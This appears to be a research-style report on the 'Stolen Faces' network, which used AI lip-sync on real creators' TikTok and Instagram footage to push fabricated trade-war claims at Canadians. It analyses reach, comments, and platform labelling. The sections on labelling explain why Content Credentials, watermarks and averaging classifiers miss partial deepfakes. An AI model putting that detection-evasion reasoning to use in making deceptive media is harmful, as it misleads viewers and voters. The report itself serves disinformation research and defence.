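Some operations exploit the authority of the people they copy as well as their charm. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory summarizes an investigation in which the fact-checking organization Full Fact found hundreds of videos that altered footage of respected doctors and health influencers to promote unproven supplements. A doctor's face makes a medical claim more believable because viewers trust doctors on medicine. Hetherington's video about dating gave her no special authority on tariffs, so it more likely helped Raven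 come across as an ordinary, sincere person speaking her mind.

Using less famous people also lowers the risk of discovery. Millions of viewers know how a prime minister sounds, but most people who came across Raven's reel would never have heard Hetherington speak. 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real womens bodies* makes a similar point about face swaps, which can be very hard to recognize as AI without the original footage beside them. Steel and colleagues think the real footage probably also helped the videos avoid automatic detection, since TikTok labelled only 4% of those built on it as AI-generated.

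The method has drawbacks for its users. The gestures come from a different speech, so a frown or a raised hand may fall on the wrong word, and looping the clip makes this worse. A real creator's followers may also recognize the face and raise the alarm, as Cole Bennett's did. A stolen clip has an original, which an avatar doesn't, so once Steel and colleagues had found Hetherington's TikTok from June, they could measure how Raven's reel differed from it.

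## What the videos told Canadians

Steel and colleagues found that 84% of the 3,201 videos (about 2,690) concerned Canada. Videos about the trade war drew 71% of the 22.1 million plays (about 15.7 million). The researchers defined the trade war broadly, to include tariffs, negotiations, boycotts and the economic fallout.

The 84% is a share of videos and the 71% is a share of plays, so subtracting one from the other would give a meaningless number. A video with ten plays counts as much toward the 84% as one with a million. A few popular videos can greatly raise the 71%, so it doesn't show what proportion of the videos were about the trade war.

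The 71% also depends on which videos count as trade-war videos. One of the Andrei Jikh reels warns of a "real estate correction", which could count as economic fallout from the tariffs or as ordinary housing news. A narrower definition would lower the figure. But trade-war videos would still lead without the network's most-played story, with about 62% of the remaining plays.

### The 48-hour ultimatum

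In that story, Trump gives Canada a 48-hour ultimatum and Carney responds by cancelling $8 billion in U.S. defence contracts. CityNews quotes the researchers as writing, "This never happened." The story appeared in 161 videos on 129 accounts (44% of the network) and drew 5.1 million plays.

| | Ultimatum story | All other videos |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 161 (5%) | 3,040 (95%) |
| Plays | 5.1 million (23%) | 17.0 million (77%) |
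| Average plays per video | about 31,700 | about 5,600 |

Ultimatum videos averaged between five and six times as many plays as the other videos. Repetition alone can't explain this, because posting more copies of a story raises its total plays but not its average per video.

The plays may have been spread very unevenly across the 161 videos. If one had drawn 2 million plays, the other 160 would have averaged about 19,400, still more than three times the average for the rest of the network. If one had drawn 4 million, the others would have averaged about 6,900, and the story would have had one hit and many ordinary copies. The totals don't show which is closer to the truth, or whether the operators repeated the story because an early version did well.

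### What the two governments had really done

Trump set deadlines that summer, but the August news coverage reported no 48-hour ultimatum. By 5 August he had threatened 50% tariffs on a wide range of Canadian goods starting 19 August, according to CFJC Today's *Carney says tone with U.S. already 'quite firm' as trade talks continue* (2026). "We have time," Carney told reporters that day. By 6 August he was calling the talks "nasty", according to Gillies's *Carney says U.S. trade talks are 'nasty' after Trump criticizes Canada's leadership* (2026). The network's first known videos appeared on 7 August.

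The real event closest to the ultimatum was the three-day extension of 18 August, which gave negotiators more time. CityNews doesn't say when the ultimatum videos first appeared, so the scriptwriter may have had this deadline, another one, or none in mind.

Canada's reply was also different. On 25 August, the government announced its promised matching tariffs on hundreds of U.S. products, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump says it's time to teach Canada 'you can't do this anymore'* (2026).

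The politicians' real language was heated enough to make the invented exchange, and its ultimatum, believable. In OPB's *Canada to announce retaliatory tariffs* (2026), Carney says in French that the Americans "want to destroy our major industries". In the article's headline, Trump tells Canada's leaders to "fall in line".

### The defence contracts

The supposed cancellation was also believable because Canada really was reconsidering a large American defence purchase. In early 2023 the government announced a $19 billion deal for F-35 fighter jets. Carney ordered a review of it in March 2025 because he thought Canada relied too heavily on the U.S. defence industry. The review was still going on in April 2026, according to CP24's *Canada is still reviewing plan to buy US fighter jets* (2026), and the defence minister wouldn't say when it would end.

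Meanwhile, Canada kept paying for some of the jets. The defence news site 19FortyFive (2026) reported that Carney had confirmed early payments towards 14 more in February, bringing Canada's commitment to 30 of the planned 88. Defence Industry Europe's *Canada weighs buying about 60 Saab Gripen fighters* (2026) described an option to stop at 30 and buy Swedish jets as well. It predicted that Canada would wait until after the U.S. elections in November to make an announcement, to avoid inflaming relations further.

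Stopping at 30 would remove 58 aircraft from the order, worth about $12.5 billion at the average price in the 2023 deal. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that $8 billion in cancelled contracts would have sounded realistic.

A week after the trade talks collapsed, Canada's F-35 order still stood. *Will Canada cancel its order for US-made F-35 jets?* (Howard, 2026) reported on 28 August that calls to abandon it were growing. Canada was also shifting other defence spending away from American suppliers. In May, Carney confirmed negotiations with the Swedish company Saab for five or six GlobalEye surveillance aircraft, according to Defence Industry Europe. He also announced incentives for foreign defence contractors to subcontract work to Canadian firms.

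The video presented a decision Canada was still considering as one Carney had already made under threat. Even if Canada later reduced the F-35 order, the story would be false, because there was no ultimatum and Carney hadn't cancelled $8 billion in contracts in response to one. But viewers who remembered the video might well take news of the reduction as confirmation.

### Fabrication, exaggeration and opinion

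Steel and colleagues write that "the most-watched videos we checked contain clear falsehoods". In their list of key findings, they don't say how many videos they checked or how they chose them, and the only false story they describe is the ultimatum. CityNews also gives only that example.

A check of the most-watched videos can't establish how much of the network's output was false. If invented stories attract more viewers than accurate ones, the most-watched videos will be false more often than the rest. The check is more useful for judging what people saw, because those videos account for so many of the plays. The ultimatum story alone shows that at least 5% of the videos and 23% of the plays involved a fabrication.

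In the same centre's June investigation of a different network, Lavigne and colleagues examined 5,894 posts on Facebook pages aimed at Canadians and found 54% of them, about 3,180, to be false or unsupported. The posts often combined a real topic with invented quotations or statistics, much as the ultimatum story combined a real trade dispute with an invented exchange. The 54% figure can't be applied to the Stolen Faces videos, because different people may have made them and because "unsupported" includes claims that nobody has shown to be false.

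Many political claims are hard to call either true or false. Some of the network's known scripts illustrate the range:

| Claim in the videos | Kind of claim | What a checker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Carney cancelled $8 billion in contracts after a 48-hour ultimatum | Fabrication | Look for the ultimatum and the cancelled contracts |
| Canada's economy "is collapsing even faster than previously thought" | Exaggeration | Choose a measure, such as employment, and compare it with past recessions |
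| A "real estate correction" is on its way | Prediction | Wait, or compare it with other forecasts |
| Canada is building a future beyond the United States | Opinion with some factual basis | Check the facts behind it, such as the talks with Saab |

The second claim is the hardest to classify, because American tariffs were hurting parts of the Canadian economy and "collapsing" has no fixed definition. But the 50% tariff covered only about 5% of Canada's exports to the United States, so it could hardly have caused a collapse by itself. Someone could still defend the claim as a figure of speech, unlike the claim about cancelled contracts.

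The two governments also disputed some of the facts. Greer blamed the failure of the talks on "new demands and walk-backs of other commitments by Canada". CFJC Today's *Carney pushes back on Trump administration claims about collapse of trade talks* (2026) reports that senior American officials claimed Carney's government had caused the talks to fail for political reasons, and that Carney rejected this claim on 3 September. A video that repeated either government's version would be one-sided, but a fact-checker without access to the negotiations couldn't fairly call it fabricated.

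A viral post on X mixed these categories in one message. On 23 August, a user shared a purported list of last-minute American demands in a post that drew about 1.2 million views. The Canadian Press checked the list in CKPG Today's *Online users claim to have detailed list of last-minute U.S. trade demands* (2026). Carney had publicly mentioned four of the items. Three were his complaints about trade deals, vehicles, and language and culture, and the fourth was an American right of first refusal on critical mineral exports.

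Trump denied the part about language, writing, "I would never interfere with Canadians speaking French!" The list also included more spending on American-made military equipment and longer drug patents. Neither government had published such a list. Someone then made a graphic that credited the list to Global News. The Canadian Press searched for the supposed headline but could not find it, and the web address on the graphic led to a blank page.

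No evidence links the Stolen Faces operators to the list. The list is a useful comparison because a reader who recognized Carney's four points might reasonably have trusted the others. The ultimatum story had less truth in it because its central events were invented, though its setting was real.

The Stolen Faces videos built on real creators' footage also misrepresent who is speaking. Raven's reel would have misled viewers about this even if every sentence in it had been accurate.

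### Arguing both sides

The network's accounts took both sides of the trade war, and its narrators claimed to be Canadian in some videos and American in others. According to the researchers, whom CityNews quotes, the videos showed Canadians "fabricated and misleading claims on both sides of the trade debate". That description doesn't establish whether the two sides got equal time.

The contradictions also appeared within single accounts, as in the six Jikh reels. Someone who read that account's whole page would have noticed the man's position change, but a viewer who came across one reel in a feed would have seen him express only one firm opinion.

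The operators could make either argument more persuasive by changing the narrator's supposed nationality. An American who calls the tariffs unfair to Canada seems to be speaking against his own country's interests, so he may appear more honest than a Canadian who makes the same complaint. A Canadian who says that Carney mishandled the talks may seem to know the consequences at first hand. It isn't clear whether the operators chose nationalities for this effect or didn't check that the scripts agreed.

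The ultimatum story could appeal to opposing groups. Canadians angry with Trump could admire Carney's defiance, while Carney's Canadian critics could see the cancelled contracts as reckless. Americans could take the story as proof that Canada was a poor ally. This broad appeal may have helped it spread, although nobody has published a breakdown of who watched it.

Steel and colleagues concluded that the operators' falsehoods set Canadians against the United States, their own government and each other. The known scripts contain material for all three conflicts, but they don't amount to a consistent political programme, which makes the operators' purpose harder to identify.

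### Alberta and the elections

Some of the videos dealt with Alberta's possible separation from Canada. The clearest example is Raven's reel, whose script includes the referendum as one of several Canadian troubles.

Such mixed scripts make it hard to measure how much attention the referendum received. If the researchers gave each video only one subject, they might have counted a reel like Raven's under the trade war and not under Alberta. Videos outside the trade-war category, including those on Alberta, Quebec, British Columbia and the U.S. midterms, drew 29% of the plays, or about 6.4 million. The votes therefore drew far less attention than the trade war, unless the trade-war videos contained a lot of election content.

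Cole Bennett, the Alberta commentator, told Serapio that the fakes using his face appeared while he was posting about the referendum. "We were leading up to a referendum and a vote, so people are online," he said, pointing out that people researching their decision would come across such videos in their feeds. This is a good reason to worry about the effect on voters, but it doesn't show that whoever made the videos wanted a particular result. Serapio doesn't say whether the network's Alberta videos favoured or opposed separation.

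Steel and colleagues write only that the network's activity "coincided" with the votes, and don't claim that the votes were its target.

Other evidence could make a stronger case for interference. Operators trying to change a result might post false voting dates, urge one side's supporters to stay home or repeatedly promote the same option. They might also post more videos about a vote as it approached and stop soon afterwards. A daily count of the Alberta and Quebec videos, with the position each one took, would help show whether the operators were campaigning or just following the news.

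## How many people saw the videos and whether they noticed

The network's 3,201 videos were played 22.1 million times, an average of about 6,900 plays each. Steel and colleagues found that 82% of the plays (about 18.1 million) were on TikTok and 18% (about 4 million) were on Instagram. The published figures don't include how many people watched or how many of them were in Canada.

### What a play measures

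TikTok and Instagram start videos automatically as people scroll, so a play may last only a second. Someone who swiped straight past Raven's 200-second reel and someone who watched it to the end each added one play. Total viewing time would reflect that difference.

The number of viewers also depends on how many of the videos each person saw. The plays came from about 11 million people if the average viewer started two videos, or about 1.1 million if the average viewer started 20. Recommendation software tends to offer people more of what they have already watched, so some viewers probably saw many of the videos. In that case, the network reached fewer people than the number of plays, but had more chances to influence each of them.

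A typical video probably drew fewer than 6,900 plays, because the ultimatum story alone accounted for almost a quarter of the total. The 36 Instagram accounts averaged about 110,000 plays each and the 257 TikTok accounts about 70,000, although the two companies may count plays differently.

Other inauthentic networks have drawn larger audiences. The 20 secession channels that Ross and colleagues found on YouTube had nearly 40 million views, or about 2 million per channel. The Stolen Faces accounts averaged about 75,000 plays each, but many had been posting for only a few weeks.

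### Far more plays than followers

The network's TikTok accounts had 16,055 followers registered in Canada and 14,467 in the United States, or 30,522 in all. Steel and colleagues say these were most of the accounts' followers, so the worldwide total must be below about 61,000, or fewer than 240 per account on average.

The accounts' 61,000 followers are too few to have produced all 18.1 million TikTok plays, since each would have had to start a video about 300 times. The average account posted about 11 videos. If each follower had watched every video from one such account once, they would have produced about 670,000 plays, less than 4% of the total. Their share could be somewhat higher if they mostly followed the busiest accounts or watched videos repeatedly.

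Other deceptive TikTok accounts have attracted far more followers. Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* describes accounts that used the logos of CNN, Telemundo and other news outlets. They had 5.5 million followers in total, an average of about 54,000 each, which is more than 200 times the Stolen Faces average.

The network's plays most likely came from TikTok's main feed, For You, which shows people videos from accounts they don't follow. Software picks each video by predicting how a user will respond, based on what she has watched, liked, shared or skipped, the video's caption and sound, and her language and country settings. If the first people to see a new video keep watching, the software is likely to show it to more. Instagram recommends short videos from strangers in a similar way.

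A new account can therefore find an audience within days, without any followers. This suited operators who were adding more than three accounts a day, and it meant they didn't have to pay for advertising. One page in a 2025 scam campaign spent about C$1,000 on Facebook advertisements that appeared on screens around 10,000 times. At that price, 22.1 million appearances would have cost about C$2.2 million.

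Some plays must have come from searches, links and videos that people sent to friends. Operators can also buy engagement. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre, tested how well platforms resist online manipulation. Fake comments on its Instagram advertisements reached 340% of the expected number after 72 hours, while TikTok resisted more strongly. No public evidence shows that the Stolen Faces operators bought plays or comments, but the totals alone can't rule it out.

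### How many viewers were Canadian

Roughly 84% of the videos were about Canada, but that figure doesn't measure how many viewers were Canadian, since Americans might also watch a video about Trump threatening Canada.

The follower figures roughly indicate where viewers lived. Nearly as many followers were registered in the United States as in Canada, but the United States has about 340 million people and Canada about 41 million, so the accounts had roughly nine times as many followers per person in Canada. This fits the researchers' conclusion that the network targets Canadians.

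Canadians made up between 26% and 53% of the TikTok followers, depending on how many followers lived in other countries. If the same share of plays came from Canada, that would be about 4.8 million to 9.5 million plays. This is only a guess, because an account's followers may differ from the much larger number of people who see one of its videos without following it. TikTok could count the Canadian plays, since it has to know a good deal about where its users are to recommend videos and sell advertising.

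### What the comments show

The researchers also looked at the comments under the videos. Only 6.3% of commenters called a video inauthentic or propaganda, according to CityNews. The rest agreed with the content or argued with it. One in ten addressed the narrator as a real person, offering thanks, praise or advice to check the facts.

CityNews doesn't report how many comments the researchers read, how they chose them or who classified them. A small sample would make the 6.3% less precise, but probably not enough to change the overall conclusion. The usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points with 200 randomly chosen comments and about 1.5 with 1,000. The choice of videos could matter more, because one early comment calling a video fake can prompt dozens of replies that say the same.

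The 6.3% also includes people who wrote "propaganda" under a video, and they may have believed that the woman in it was real and sincerely spreading propaganda. The share of commenters who spotted the fake could therefore be lower than 6.3%.

But some of the remaining 94% may have suspected AI and argued about tariffs anyway. The comments to the narrator are better evidence that people were fooled, because few would thank or advise someone they thought was fake. Those who told her to check her facts doubted the script but apparently thought she was real. A viewer could know the news well enough to reject the story about a 48-hour ultimatum and still not notice that software had redrawn the narrator's mouth.

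### A scam that most commenters spotted

Commenters reacted very differently to scam advertisements during Canada's 2025 federal election. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) examined advertisements that imitated news outlets such as CBC and CTV to promote fraudulent investments. Some used deepfakes of Mark Carney. Of 770 public comments, about three quarters flagged the falsehood as fake. The others expressed belief in it or couldn't be classified.

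| | Scam advertisements, 2025 | Stolen Faces videos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main platform | Facebook | TikTok |
| Apparent speaker or source | Carney and well-known news outlets | Mostly little-known creators |
| What viewers were asked to do | Invest, typically about $350 | Usually nothing obvious |
| Comments calling it fake | About 75% | At most 6.3% |

The gap is about twelvefold, too large for sampling error to explain, but the two groups of commenters were looking at different kinds of content. A little-known TikTok creator complaining about tariffs is not unusual, whereas a prime minister recommending a cryptocurrency platform is odd in itself, and a request for money gives people another reason to be suspicious.

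Lavigne and colleagues also easily found Canadians denouncing the scam advertisements on social media, and the press had covered similar ones earlier in the year. The Stolen Faces network had no such publicity until 12 November, and its videos didn't disclose their use of AI. The comparison shows that Canadians can recognize some AI-assisted deception, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the quality of the fakes.

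### Why commenters may not represent viewers

Most people who watch a video never comment on it. Lavigne and colleagues warned that people who recognize a fake may be more likely to comment, which would make an audience seem better at spotting fakes than it is. On TikTok, they could instead be less likely to comment, because they can simply swipe to the next video. Account owners can also delete comments, so the operators could have removed some of the accusations.

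If 6.3% of comments flagged the videos, the share of viewers who noticed the fakes depends on how likely those viewers were to comment. If they were three times as likely to comment as other viewers, about 2% of viewers noticed. If they were a fifth as likely, about 25% did. Both estimates assume that everyone who flagged a video had spotted the fake and that nobody who spotted it left a different kind of comment.

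A survey can reach people who don't comment, but it can't identify those who saw a fake and never realized it. During the 2025 campaign, Lavigne and colleagues asked 2,656 Canadians whether they had seen a post or webpage falsely imitating a news source in the past month. About 24% said yes, 51% said no and 24% were unsure. Of those who said yes, 60% had recognized the deception immediately and 40% only later.

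Anyone who never recognized it would have answered "no" or "unsure", so the 60% leaves out the people who were most thoroughly fooled. Asking Canadians whether they had seen a Stolen Faces video would raise the same problem. A better test would show people a mix of real and altered videos and ask them to judge each one, ideally in a feed where they weren't already looking for fakes.

Knowing the person on screen probably helps viewers spot a fake, as it did when Cole Bennett's followers alerted him to the videos. TikTok's feed mostly showed the network's videos to people who didn't know the person in them.

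### Deepfakes in the 2025 election

The closest Canadian study of how far AI-made political material spreads found small audiences. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the 28 April vote. They used an AI detector to find synthetic images and another model to sort them by apparent purpose, such as satire, propaganda or defamation.

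The detector flagged 5.86% of the images. In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, it correctly classified 99.2% of the real ones and 77.9% of the fakes. Correcting for both kinds of error gives a true share of about 6.6%. Livernoche and colleagues use "deepfake" broadly, so that share includes jokes, edited logos and pictures unrelated to politics.

Flagged images made up 7.9% of the posts collected from X but drew only 0.52% of the views there. On average, a flagged image received about a sixteenth as many views as an ordinary one. Flagged images that were politically harmful drew 0.12% of views. Livernoche and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were present in the election conversation but had modest reach.

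The exception was realistic fabrications that resembled news images, which were less common but drew more views than most other political deepfakes. The Stolen Faces videos resemble these more than the cartoons and memes that made up much of the sample.

The study was also poorly suited to finding a network like this one because it covered still images and left out TikTok and Instagram. On X, it excluded users with fewer than 100 followers to reduce spam. The Stolen Faces accounts on TikTok averaged between about 120 and 240 followers, so the same cutoff might have excluded many of them. A small following was a reasonable sign of low reach when people mostly saw posts from accounts they followed, but it is a poor one on a platform where the main feed mostly shows videos from strangers.

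Neither the 2025 results nor the 22.1 million plays show how large the deepfakes' reach was in 2026 compared with everything else Canadians watched. Calculating a share like the 0.12% would require the total number of plays that political videos received on TikTok in Canada that autumn, which nobody has published.

### Whether such videos change opinions

Play counts and comments don't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Researchers usually test this by randomly assigning some people to see a message and others to see something else, then comparing their answers. Random assignment matters because people who choose to watch videos attacking Carney may have disliked him already.

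Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested the credibility of political deepfakes with 5,750 Americans in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. Up to half of the participants found fabricated videos of public officials credible, but the videos were no more credible than the same misinformation in a text headline or an audio recording.

An earlier experiment, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues' *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), gave 7,609 Americans political messages as videos or written transcripts, or gave them no message. People were more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video than when they read a transcript, but video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes.

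These results suggest that the stolen faces may have done more to attract viewers than to persuade them. A written claim that Carney had cancelled $8 billion in defence contracts might have been about as believable as a video of someone saying so, but few people on TikTok would have kept reading a plain block of text.

There are other reasons to expect small effects on votes. Lavigne and colleagues cite research showing that a few advertisements or media items barely change how people vote, because people interpret new material through the views they already hold. Many plays of the network's videos may have lasted only seconds. The accounts also argued both sides of the trade war, so any changes of opinion may have partly cancelled out.

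The case for concern depends less on votes, because a viewer can keep supporting the same party and still come to believe that Trump issued a 48-hour ultimatum. The story was played 5.1 million times. If, to use hypothetical numbers, those plays came from a million people and one in 20 believed the story, 50,000 people would have a false idea of what their government had done, even though most viewers weren't fooled.

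Deepfakes may also damage trust among people who aren't fooled. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. Participants were more likely to feel unsure about it than to believe it, and this uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. Lavigne and colleagues worried that the scam advertisements could similarly weaken trust in party leaders, news organizations and elections.

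It isn't clear how far this applies to the Stolen Faces videos. Viewers of the Obama fake could compare it with what they knew of him, but most of the network's viewers had nothing to compare its videos with, and the comments suggest that few were suspicious. They would have had little reason to lose trust in online video until they learned about the deception, perhaps from the news coverage in November.

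Most experiments also measure the effect of one or two exposures, whereas TikTok's feed could have shown an interested viewer dozens of these videos over several weeks. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, and the network told the ultimatum story in 161 videos. Researchers could test the effect of repetition by showing one group of Canadians several of those videos over a few weeks, showing a comparison group unrelated videos, and later asking both groups whether Carney had cancelled the contracts. They should also record how far each person's views moved and in which direction, because an average change of zero could mean that nobody changed their mind or that the two sides had moved further apart.

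## Why automatic AI labels missed most of the videos

Most people who saw the network's videos didn't know the person on screen, so an AI label was one of the few warnings they could have had. The McGill researchers found that 92% of the network's AI-avatar videos carried an AI label, but only 4% of those built on real creators' footage did. According to Steel and colleagues, none of the videos disclosed the use of AI, so the labels must have come from TikTok, not the operators.

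The researchers' key findings don't include the number of videos behind the 4%, but the gap between 4% and 92% is too wide to be due to chance. Even with only 50 videos of each kind, TikTok would have labelled 46 of the avatar videos and two of the others. A more realistic concern is that the selection of avatars was narrow. If most of them came from one program, the 92% would mainly reflect how TikTok treats that program's output.

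The share of the network's TikTok videos that TikTok labelled depends on how many used avatars and how many used real footage. If a fifth used avatars, TikTok would have labelled about 22% of all the videos. It would have missed most of them as long as less than about 52% used avatars.

Other investigators have also found low rates like the 4%, so the 92% is more surprising. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* examines TikTok accounts that use AI tools and automation to produce their posts. It estimates that TikTok actively labelled less than 1.38% of AI content, while the accounts left half of theirs unlabelled. Indicator's October 2025 audit of hundreds of synthetic images and videos found that platforms frequently failed to label them.

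The 4% and 92% figures apply only to TikTok. The key findings give no equivalent figure for the network's 36 Instagram accounts, and one would be harder to calculate because Instagram puts some AI notices in a menu.

### What posters have to disclose

The simplest way to label a video is to ask the person posting it whether they used AI. The poster ticks a box or writes a notice, and the platform shows the disclosure to viewers. This works even when AI has changed only a small part of the picture, but only if the poster knows the rules and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

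TikTok's rules clearly covered the Stolen Faces videos. They require a clear label when someone uses AI or editing to depict people or scenes realistically, according to the text that ConductAtlas, an online archive of platform rules, captured on 25 September 2026. The requirement extends to realistic content that AI has significantly edited, according to Gearbriefly's (2026) May summary of TikTok's help page, so starting with real footage doesn't exempt anyone. Cartoon-style AI content was exempt when Fortune (2024) described the policy.

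A label wouldn't have made the ultimatum story acceptable under TikTok's rules. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* quotes TikTok's September 2025 rules, which banned content "misleading about matters of public importance" even if it was labeled. The version that took effect on 24 September 2026, partway through the network's activity, kept a similar ban for AI-generated content.

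According to Meta's help page, the company may require a label on digitally created or altered media if it is photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio. Raven's reel would fit one of the page's examples, "a reel narrated with a realistic AI-generated voiceover", even if the mouth had not been redrawn. Meta warns that it may penalize people who leave out a required label.

Instagram also has a label for whole profiles, but it doesn't fit stolen footage well. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* explains that accounts built around an AI persona must add the label or lose recommendations, while creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need it. Raven's reel fit neither category because it showed a real woman who had nothing to do with the account.

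On 2 December 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook will limit the reach of realistic AI content that lacks a required label and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). This could hurt a network that depends on recommendations, as Stolen Faces probably did. But Meta has to detect the content first, and Instagram acknowledged that its automated systems can't identify every AI-generated post (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*).

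The new rules exempt minor AI edits. Redrawing a person's mouth alters little of the picture but changes everything they appear to say, so Meta would have to judge an edit by its effect on meaning as well as its size.

### Labels based on information in the file

Platforms can also read information that software has stored in a video file. The best-known system for this is Content Credentials. It follows a standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it.

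A program that supports the standard adds a record of how it made or changed the file. It signs the record cryptographically and includes a digital fingerprint of the content, so anyone checking the file can tell if the record or the content has changed. When someone uploads the file, the platform checks the signature and reads the record. If the record shows that AI was used, the platform can add a label without analysing the picture.

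TikTok began reading Content Credentials in May 2024 to label uploads from some other companies' tools (TikTok, 2024). It was already labelling content made with its own AI effects. By October 2026, it had labelled more than 3 billion videos using Content Credentials, creators' own labels and invisible watermarks, according to a Taiwanese news report by 黃 (2026), *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統*. An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound that software can recognize. We can't tell from that total how many AI videos these methods missed.

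File information shows AI use only if a program recorded it. If a lip-sync program doesn't support the standard, the finished video won't have a valid record of the new mouth, even if the original footage had credentials. Many websites and editing programs also discard these records when they save or compress a file. A missing record is almost no help in judging whether a video is genuine, because most genuine videos don't have one either.

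Some automatic tools cover even less content. *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (Chen, 2026) describes a transparency tool that TikTok announced in November alongside its likeness detection tool for public figures. Any user can try the transparency tool, but it covers only content made in apps owned by TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance.

Even a complete and accurate record may not lead to a label on the post itself. Meta puts its "AI info" label directly on a post when it finds a signal that AI created the content. If the signal indicates that AI only modified the content, the label appears in the post's options menu instead. Instagram could therefore have treated a lip-sync deepfake with an accurate record as modified footage and left the post itself unlabeled.

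Few people are likely to look in that menu. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that people saw AI labels on Instagram more than 1 trillion times during 29 days in October 2024, and clicked on them or took some other action more than 60 million times. That is about one action for every 17,000 views, even though those labels were already visible.

Meta had softened its labels after complaints from people with genuine pictures. Its original "Made with AI" label, introduced in May 2024, also appeared on content with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Meta then changed the wording to "AI info". PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reports that Meta announced another change that September, so that the label would seem less like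 a penalty for photographers who had used AI to adjust a real photo. A lip-sync deepfake, like a retouched photo, is mostly genuine, so a rule that relaxes labeling for retouched photos can also relax it for deepfakes.

### Labels based on the picture and sound

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, in this case real and AI-made videos. Developers train it on examples of both until it learns patterns that tell them apart, such as unnatural skin texture or flicker between frames. It then scores a new video based on its picture, sound or both. The platform adds a label when the score passes a chosen threshold.

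Genuine footage in a partly faked video can lower the video's AI-detection score. In an invented example, a classifier scores each small patch of the picture from 0 (real) to 1 (AI-made) and averages the results. If it gives genuine patches 0.1 and generated ones 0.9, and the redrawn area fills 5% of the frame, the whole frame scores only 0.14.

| Video | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
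| Honest video | 100% × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Lip-sync deepfake | 95% × 0.1 + 5% × 0.9 | 0.14 |
| AI avatar | 100% × 0.9 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier would label the avatar and miss the deepfake, much as TikTok did. A classifier that scored the mouth separately would give the deepfake's mouth a score of 0.9 and label it. TikTok hasn't published enough about its system to show which classifier it resembles more.

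Even a classifier that concentrates on the mouth can be accurate in laboratory tests and still miss fakes on TikTok. It may have learned the flaws of particular lip-sync programs and so fail to recognize the output of a new one. Platforms also compress videos, which removes some of the fine detail that distinguishes a generated mouth from a real one.

### Whether real footage explains the gap

The McGill researchers think the videos probably avoid being flagged as AI because they use footage of real people, CityNews reports. That would explain the gap between 4% and 92%, but the gap doesn't show that a redrawn mouth is impossible to detect.

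A classifier that looked only for mismatched timing would probably not flag videos made with the VidDub lip-sync system, but a lip-reading program misread far more words from the mouths VidDub generated than from real ones.

Raven's 200-second reel would contain about 500 words at a normal speaking pace. At the error rates from VidDub's tests, the program would misread about 85 words if the mouth were real and 250 if VidDub had redrawn it. A classifier could use that large difference, even though the footage around the mouth is genuine. But the tests used a standard set of talking-face videos. The program might make many more mistakes with real people who mumble, turn away or film themselves in poor light, and a classifier would have to distinguish them from deepfakes.

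The synthetic voices are another reason to doubt that genuine footage makes detection impossible. Since about 94% of the network's videos had them, most of the ones with real footage almost certainly did too. TikTok left nearly all of these videos unlabelled. Either its system failed to recognize the voices or a synthetic voice wasn't enough to trigger a label. The second explanation is plausible because many people use text-to-speech to narrate ordinary videos about recipes or games.

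File information could also explain much of the gap. If the operators made their avatars with a program that adds Content Credentials or a watermark TikTok can read, and changed the creators' mouths with one that doesn't, TikTok would have automatically labelled the avatars and missed the other videos, even if it never analysed the picture. This explanation is plausible because AI Forensics found a low labelling rate for AI content in general, and a classifier that reliably recognized avatars should have caught more of that content.

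Researchers could compare these explanations by posting harmless test videos from several avatar and lip-sync programs to private accounts. File information would be the likely cause if TikTok labelled only the avatars from programs that mark their files, while a classifier would be more likely if it labelled avatars from all the programs. TikTok could answer the question more easily by publishing what triggered the labels on this network's videos.

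### What catching more would cost

TikTok could probably label more deepfakes by lowering its detection threshold, but it would also mislabel more honest videos. Honest videos vastly outnumber deepfakes, so even a small error rate would mean many wrong labels.

The counts in the table are illustrative and based on a million uploads, of which 1,000 are lip-sync deepfakes and 999,000 are genuine. The last row uses the error rates of the image detector from Livernoche and colleagues' study of the 2025 election. Lip-sync videos may well be harder to classify than images.

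| Detector | Deepfakes labelled | Honest videos labelled | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 4%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 67% |
| Catches 77.9%, wrongly flags 0.8% | 779 | 7,992 | 91% |

The last detector catches almost 20 times as many deepfakes as the first, but about ten of every 11 labels it applies are wrong. If TikTok's labels were wrong that often, viewers might learn to ignore them, and honest creators would have to explain that their videos were real.

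Meta's new policy makes such mistakes more serious because a flagged post reaches fewer people. Creators can request a review, but a video about that day's news may be out of date by the time they win.

A correct label can also be unhelpful. If a creator used AI to dub her own video into French and match her mouth movements to the new audio, the video could carry the same label as Raven's reel, which made someone appear to say things without her knowledge. Viewers also couldn't tell from the label whether Trump had really issued an ultimatum.

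### Looking for accounts instead of videos

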